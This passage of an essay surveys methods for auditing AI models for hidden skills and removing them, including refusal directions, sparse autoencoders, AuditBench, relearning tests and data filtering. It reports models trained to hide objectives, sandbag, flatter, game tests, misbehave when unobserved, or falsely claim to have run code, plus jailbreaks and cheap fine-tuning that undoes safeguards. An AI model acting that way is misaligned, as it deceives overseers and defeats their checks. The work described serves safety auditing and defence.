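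When a computation is spread over many parts of a network, the remaining parts may compensate for a deleted one. Deletion can also seem to work if the auditor tests it on the photos they used to find the feature, because performance may drop sharply on those photos even though the skill survives on photos with other clues.

The table shows what the auditor would see in each case.

| Use | Combination | Curve | Spread-out computation |
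|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a list | Harmless general labels | Many vague, overlapping labels | Nothing relevant until late |
| Watching a direction | Silence when the clues are unfamiliar | Silence over much of the curve | Silence in early layers |
| Deleting a feature | A small drop, or damage to other skills | Some values confused, others intact | Little change, as other parts take over |

These are predictions from simple geometry. The evidence from real models is mixed, and for at least one trait a single direction works very well.

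### Refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one difference-of-means direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. The tested models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing after the researchers removed the direction from every layer and token. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too.

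Later studies found that more directions are involved. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), searched for cones, each of which contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. They drew 256 directions from each cone and tested what removing them did. In every model, they found cones whose directions controlled refusal. These cones had up to five dimensions, which is still very few for activations with thousands. Because the cones were trained to have this effect, some of their directions might overshoot, as directions learned by DAS can.

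*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models tend to decline. Some were harmful, while others were incomplete, too ambiguous to answer or beyond the model's abilities. Each set gave its own direction, and the cosine between any two was typically 0.4–0.6. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one leaves √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 87% of the other's length, so deleting one kind of refusal should leave much of the others intact.

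In one experiment, researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or impossible. An auditor who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that the models no longer refused requests.

But the same study also supports the simpler view. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly. Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger number of specialized ones.

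The choice of direction also matters for alarms. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes earlier research by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppress the refusal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. An alarm on the refusal direction would miss these jailbreaks, but one on the harmfulness direction could still detect them.

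A single direction may be enough to capture refusal because the choice between refusing and complying carries at most one bit of information, far less than naming a neighborhood does. Finding or removing a refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that an auditor could find or delete a precise geographic skill in the same way.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

A detector can also succeed where a list of features fails. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoder features and ordinary linear probes detect harmful intent in requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B.

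The detectors were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other collections. The test included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as a request to put that text in capital letters. A detector that only looked for alarming words would fail on these harmless requests.

A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the full probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

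The researchers also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did significantly worse than the probe on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. An auditor relying on the feature list would have had trouble finding a property that one weighted sum of the original activations could predict almost perfectly.

Smith and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case the probe detects a mixture of many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Alternatively, it may be a basic concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. The same two explanations are possible whenever a dictionary lacks a San Francisco feature but a probe can detect the city.

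Samuel Marks, who studies alignment auditing at Anthropic, objected that this was a poor test of whether a dictionary breaks activations down correctly, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalize better than an ordinary probe. His point about generalization is fair, but it doesn't explain why single features fit the training data poorly or why the reconstruction loses information. A DeepMind researcher replied similarly that the size of the gap suggested a failure to find the right concepts.

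The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and several other disappointing results, but kept them as a tool. They had helped the team find flaws in the data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found no consistent advantage over simple baselines, and simpler methods gave similar results in finding flawed data.

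Unlike a probe, a dictionary can in principle reveal something nobody suspected, and this is the use that auditing exercises test most directly.

### The hidden-objective audit

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

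Sparse autoencoder features helped in this audit, one of the best-known successes for localized features. However, the comparison between teams doesn't isolate what the features contributed. Seth and Sankarapu write that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data, but that data alone could have revealed the objective.

Marks, who led the work, later noted that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to using the features. He concluded that the data was easier to understand without interpretability tools than the researchers had realized. The audit still shows that investigators can use features to find something they were not told about.

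### AuditBench

A test with one model and four teams is too small to measure how often a tool helps. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test in February 2026 with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or expressing skepticism about AI regulation.

They implanted each behavior by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess to the behavior, using either a milder or a stronger method. These combinations give four models per behavior.

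An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor. It questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, which were plain chat alone and plain chat with each of 12 added tools. They ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

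| Added to plain chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Set openings for replies with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. The helper model writes many different openings, and the auditor reads the continuations. Without the helper, text completion and the two similar tools did no better than plain chat.

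Honesty steering adds a direction that separates honest responses from dishonest ones. The steered models often produced false confessions, which led the auditor to investigate misbehavior the models didn't have.

#### What the features added

The researchers recorded activations at layer 50 on 50 generic prompts and collected the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four kinds of model.

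Localized features did help in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. For one such model, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. But the auditor succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

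In other cases, the features were relevant but the auditor didn't draw the right conclusion. For example, some models wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the underlying problem. The features pointed to input and output formats in competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The effect of the five tools that use activations depended heavily on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents with the milder protection against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger protection, they lowered it by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on conversations.

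#### What the benchmark can't show

None of these results shows that the shape of a representation caused a failure. The auditor may have misunderstood good evidence, or the generic prompts may not have triggered the behavior. For example, one behavior is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and a prompt that doesn't mention such a researcher is unlikely to trigger it. None of the tools that use activations helped with that behavior.

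The filtering step could in principle remove informative combinations of features. If features for steep streets, fog and garage doors, which together suggest San Francisco, were active on the same token, a language model might find no common theme and discard the combination. Sheshadri and colleagues added the filter to reduce noise and didn't test whether it removes such combinations.

The benchmark also covers tendencies that the researchers had recently implanted, whereas CLIP's geographic skill developed during its main training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so behaviors that arise more diffusely may be harder to find. In that case, their results would overestimate how well the tools work on skills learned during main training. The results may also underestimate what a better auditor could do with the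 same tools, since the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far from the most capable model available. The 896 runs cover only 14 behaviors in one base model.

Researchers could directly test whether the form of a representation affects audits by implanting the same skill in different ways, for example along one direction in some models and as a combination of existing features in others. If auditors with feature lists did worse on the combinations, while auditors who could only chat with the models did equally well on both, the form of the representation would be the likely cause.

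### Behaviors that nobody implanted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested similar tools on behaviors that arose in ordinary use. Its program looks for unexpected responses from a model, edits the prompt and checks whether the behavior changes.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

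The researchers then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also consult sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a model that describes a whole activation in words. None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three AI companies. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, also without success.

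The tools changed the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior, but rarely connected the two. NLA descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behavior.

This result also makes localization a less convincing explanation for the poor results with feature lists. Neither an NLA nor an activation oracle requires a concept to have its own direction, yet they did no better than the features. The task favored the baseline, though, because the conversation often contains strong hints about the cause. The predictors also couldn't run interventions.

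### What system cards rely on

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's 2026 cards show how one developer combines internal and behavioral evidence. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features, and graphs of how features influence one another.

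Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, also used features. An outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes a dictionary trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. The researchers estimated which features mattered by calculating how strongly the output would respond to small changes in each.

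Anthropic was using NLAs in its internal analysis by July, when it released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model places this work in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, after the behavioral tests. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same method, in which an AI investigator reads a transcript along with NLA descriptions of the activations and looks for places where the two differ.

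In one case, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although the model had no way to run code. The NLA's description of the activations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This is useful evidence about whether the false claim was an innocent mistake, and getting it didn't require finding a dedicated feature for fabrication.

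However, the investigator mostly examined transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the activations all came from the early version. The method therefore mainly helps explain behavior Anthropic has already noticed and is unlikely to reveal a skill the model never displays. The card also doesn't give a detection rate for the method, so a lack of worrying descriptions is hard to interpret.

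Most of the alignment evidence in the September card is behavioral. The main automated audit consisted of about 4,100 investigations per model, each usually containing many conversations. To check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills), Anthropic examined 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests but did not use activations. A grading model found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

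Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones. Probes showed promise but also raised false alarms.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioral tests can't prove the absence of a hidden property, because a model that conceals it during testing produces the same results as a model without it. They think interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill this gap alone. An unused skill can also go undetected, even when the model conceals nothing. If nobody asks the model which street a photo shows, the transcripts contain no street-level guesses, and if the skill is a combination of general features, a feature list contains no location label. To find out whether the model has the skill, an auditor has to make it attempt the task, after fine-tuning it on a few examples if necessary.

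## Auditing and removing a skill whose location is unknown

An auditor can find out whether a model is able to name the neighborhood in a photo even if no one knows where in the network that skill is located. Testing the skill directly takes the least effort. Fine-tuning the model before the test takes more, and using tools that translate activations into words takes the most, because someone has to train such a tool on the model's activations.

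### Testing at the right resolution

A test has to be as detailed as the skill it measures, so the auditor should ask for a photo's neighborhood and not just its city. The photos should be new and have no readable signs, and there should be enough of them to detect the weakest skill worth detecting.

Suppose the auditor shows the model 100 photos, each from a different street, and asks it to pick the right neighborhood out of ten for each. Guessing would give ten right answers on average and 16 or more only 4% of the time, so the auditor might count a score of at least 16 as evidence of skill. A model with a true accuracy of 20% would score that high 87% of the time, but a model with a true accuracy of 12% would do so only 14% of the time.

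A high score on a clean test shows that the model has the skill, but a low score has several possible explanations. The model may decline to answer, as GPT-5.2 often did in the GeoGuesser test, or it may need to reason in writing before it answers. Varying the prompt and the reasoning settings can rule out some explanations, but not the possibility that the model is deliberately underperforming.

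### Fine-tuning to bring out a hidden skill

A little fine-tuning can often overcome refusals and concealment. In a 2024 study, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained models to show certain skills only when given a password, and found that a small amount of fine-tuning brought out the skills without the password.

However, fine-tuning can also teach a skill that the model never had. The retrained CLIP encoders scored about twice as high on the Los Angeles areas as the frozen one, perhaps partly because they had memorized locations. An auditor can avoid this by leaving the target out of the training data. For example, the auditor could fine-tune the model to name neighborhoods in Seattle, Chicago and Boston, then test it on San Francisco. The training would teach the model the answer format, but not which streets belong to Twin Peaks. If the San Francisco score rose well above chance, most of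 that knowledge must have been there already. If it stayed low, the model might still have knowledge that this training failed to bring out.

Another approach is to measure how easily a model learns something. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden tendency needs fewer changes to its weights before it shows that tendency openly. They pick a random fraction p of the trainable weights and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps, on blatant examples of the behavior. Another AI model then scores the responses to new prompts, and the result is

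recovered share = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

They compare this share with a control model's, or with the same model's share for an unrelated behavior. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if p is close to 1, every model learns the behavior and the difference disappears.

In the main experiment, the researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review the responses. One of them, for example, then failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Five control models always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish the two groups. When the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the weights, each misbehaving model learned its own hidden behavior faster than its control did. In a second test without controls, they trained each of the five models on all five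 behaviors, and four of the models learned their own behavior far more readily than the other behaviors. The exception was the model that left lists of tasks unfinished, a behavior that none of the models learned well.

The method also worked on behaviors that nobody had implanted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it couldn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

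The evidence from AuditBench is weaker. Limited fine-tuning separated seven of its models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with p at 10–20%, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviors. But the researchers chose models that showed their behaviors clearly. Part of the gap could also come from the earlier fine-tuning that produced the seven models, which the original model did not undergo.

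Kane and colleagues say their work doesn't establish the method as a reliable auditing tool. They did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit or measure how often it misses a behavior or flags one that isn't there. An auditor needs examples of the suspected behavior, and it is unclear how closely these must match the model's actual behavior. The method also doesn't identify which prompts trigger the behavior.

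The study covers tendencies, which are things all the models could do but did at different rates, so it doesn't show that the method can separate a model that has a skill, such as neighborhood geolocation, from one that lacks it. An auditor could try this by comparing how easily a model learns San Francisco's real neighborhoods with how easily it learns invented districts whose borders cut across them. Any model might learn the real neighborhoods faster because they look more uniform, so the auditor would also need a control model known to lack the skill.

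### Asking for a description of an activation

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders can describe an activation in words even if the skill has no feature of its own. An auditor could record a model's activation after it processes a photo of Twin Peaks but before it writes anything, then ask an oracle where the photo was taken.

A correct answer would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an oracle is a language model and may know San Francisco well. If the activation represented only a steep road, fog and a huge antenna tower, the oracle might infer Twin Peaks from those clues. Very flexible probes have the same problem. To control for the oracle's own knowledge, the auditor can give it a written list of the visible clues. If the oracle names the neighborhood just as often from the list, its success with the activation doesn't show that the model had identified the place.

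A wrong answer is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the oracle succeeds on places the model certainly recognizes. Even a correct description may not help. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best activation-based tools and outperformed plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent often used its tools too little, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from good evidence.

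### Judging removal by relearning

If an audit finds the skill, the developer may want to remove it. Deleting a feature or direction might reduce the model's neighborhood score to chance while leaving most of the skill in the weights. To measure what is left, a researcher can run a relearning test, which fine-tunes the treated model on the removed subject and records how much training it takes to match an untreated model.

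Any capable model can learn a subject from examples, so no removal can make relearning impossible. A useful test compares the treated model's learning speed with that of a model that never learned the subject. If the treated model learns much faster, it has kept part of the skill.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this comparison for biology, using 254-million-weight models trained on Wikipedia. They treated one model with RMU, a common removal method that fine-tunes a model until its activations on the unwanted subject point in a random direction, while its activations on other text stay about the same. The treated model recovered its knowledge of biology in 50 training steps, while a model trained without articles on biology or related sciences needed 350, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

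In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test with medicine on models of up to about a billion weights. The table shows how many tokens on the removed subject each model needed to catch up.

| Study | Method | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov (biology) | RMU | 13 million |
| Shilov (biology) | Biology articles left out | 85 million |
| Shilov (biology) | Related sciences left out too | 92 million |
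| Glarou (medicine) | Medical documents left out | 0.10 million |
| Glarou (medicine) | Medical documents left out, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Glarou (medicine) | Medical words left out | 0.23 million |
| Glarou (medicine) | Documents left out, plus suppression | 2.09 million |

The numbers are comparable only within each study. Shilov and colleagues used about 260,000 biology tokens in every step, more than three of the four medical models needed in total.

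The suppression in the last row happens during the main training. After every 50 ordinary steps, the researchers added one step that made medical text less likely. Relearning then took 20 times as much training as it did after leaving out documents alone, compared with 3 times in their smallest model. The added steps also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. Relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of what the model had seen in training, and Glarou and Jaggi report that fine-tuning undid every method they tested.

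### Leaving the skill out of the training data

Filtering removes the relevant data before training, so it doesn't matter where the network would have stored the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest test of this approach, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents that contained terms related to biological weapons, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

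Such fine-tuning takes many steps but costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made their largest protein-sequence model, with 3 billion weights, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but not in other organisms. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored its performance for $80 or less.

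Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, but about the same on other subjects.

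A linear probe on the filtered model could still distinguish medical from nonmedical words almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered one. The probes did much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A direction that marks a subject is therefore poor evidence that the model has any skill in that subject.

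To apply this to CLIP, a developer could delete neighborhood names from the captions but keep the photos and the remaining words. CLIP would still learn something about the neighborhood from captions that mention a local theater or park. Users could also link photos to places by looking up similar photos with known coordinates, which is how CLIP got its results on IM2GPS. O'Brien and colleagues found a comparable weakness in their filtered models, which answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

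### Giving the skill a known place during training

A developer can also decide in advance which part of a network will learn a skill. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this called gradient routing. During training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the example's label, so that different parts of the network learn from different data.

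Suppose a model's score for Twin Peaks is a + b, where a is a shared weight and b is a weight set aside for neighborhoods. Both start at zero, and training should bring the sum to 1 for photos of Twin Peaks. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each, so deleting b removes only half the score. If the training program blocks changes to a on these photos, only b changes. It rises to 1, so deleting b removes the whole score.

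This can work even if some photos have no label. Once b reaches 1, an unlabeled photo of Twin Peaks produces no error and leaves a unchanged. Researchers call the corresponding effect in real networks "absorption", because the reserved part absorbs most of what the rest would otherwise learn from unlabeled examples.

#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. For an example labeled as unwanted, the program computes all the gradients, then sets those for the shared weights to zero. For an example labeled as harmless, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled examples update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocked the gradients of activations instead, which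 disturbed other parts of the training and let more unwanted information into the shared weights.

In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the model's Spanish ability, the remaining network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text.

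To remove biology from the Wikipedia model, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At the same level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than either filtered model. Relearning biology took 350 steps, the same as for the strictly filtered model. Training took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

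#### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. One training run with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language could replace five runs on differently filtered data. In a test on children's stories, the model with a module removed did as well on the remaining topics as the full model would have after 94% of its training. The equivalent figure for data filtering was 96%.

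GRAM has the clearest advantage when labels are missing. With half the training data unlabeled, the GRAM model did as well on the removed subjects as the full model had after 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as the full model had after 85%, because the filter let the unlabeled examples through. However, the relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and the two largest model sizes had a single run each. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted skill overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

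That warning applies to geolocation. If a network recognizes Twin Peaks from steep roads, fog and architecture, a reserved module might hold only the last step, which links these clues to the name. Removing the module would stop the model from naming the neighborhood, but someone could probably rebuild that step from a modest number of labeled photos.

#### Moving a skill after training

Most developers already have trained models. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move existing knowledge into parts of the model that can be removed. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each mixture-of-experts layer and trains the router to send text on the unwanted subject to them. The developer then removes the new experts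 and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Version | Weapons-related test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
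| Same, after further fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then cut | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Cutting out the experts removed only about a third of the above-chance score, so most of the knowledge was still in the original parts or had been copied there. RMU accounted for much of the remaining reduction. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material. Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8% result, but it requires the developer to keep the experts attached during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the public model can fine-tune only the version without them, which brought the score back to 63.0%. That is still lower than with ordinary RMU, where the same fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%.

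### Wording the result

An audit report should claim no more than its tests support. The examples below use invented figures. After a search through features found nothing, an auditor could write:

> "We searched a dictionary of 24,576 features from one layer and found none that singles out a San Francisco neighborhood. The same search found 12 of 20 equally rare places that the model is known to represent (60%, with a 95% interval of 39–78%). We did not test whether the model can name neighborhoods."

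This wording makes no claim about what the model knows. After behavioral tests found nothing, the auditor could write:

> "On 1,000 new photos, each from a different street, the model chose the right one of ten San Francisco neighborhoods 10.4% of the time (95% interval 8.7–12.4%; guessing gives 10%). Fine-tuning on 2,000 photos from other cities did not raise the score. These results apply to the prompts and training we used, and do not rule out that the model underperformed deliberately."

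When both kinds of test find nothing, their misses may be correlated, as with two dictionaries. If the behavioral tests miss the skill 20% of the time and the feature search 40%, both would miss it 8% of the time, provided their errors are independent. In the worst case, the search misses the skill every time the behavioral tests do, and the joint figure is 20%. Starting from a 50% belief that the model has the skill, and assuming no false alarms, the auditor should end up at about 7% in the independent case and 17% in the worst case. The report could then say:

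> "We found no sign that the model can name San Francisco neighborhoods in its answers or in the features we searched. Both tests could miss the same weak skill, so we do not treat them as independent. Someone with the weights may be able to train the model to name neighborhoods, and we have not measured how many photos that would take."
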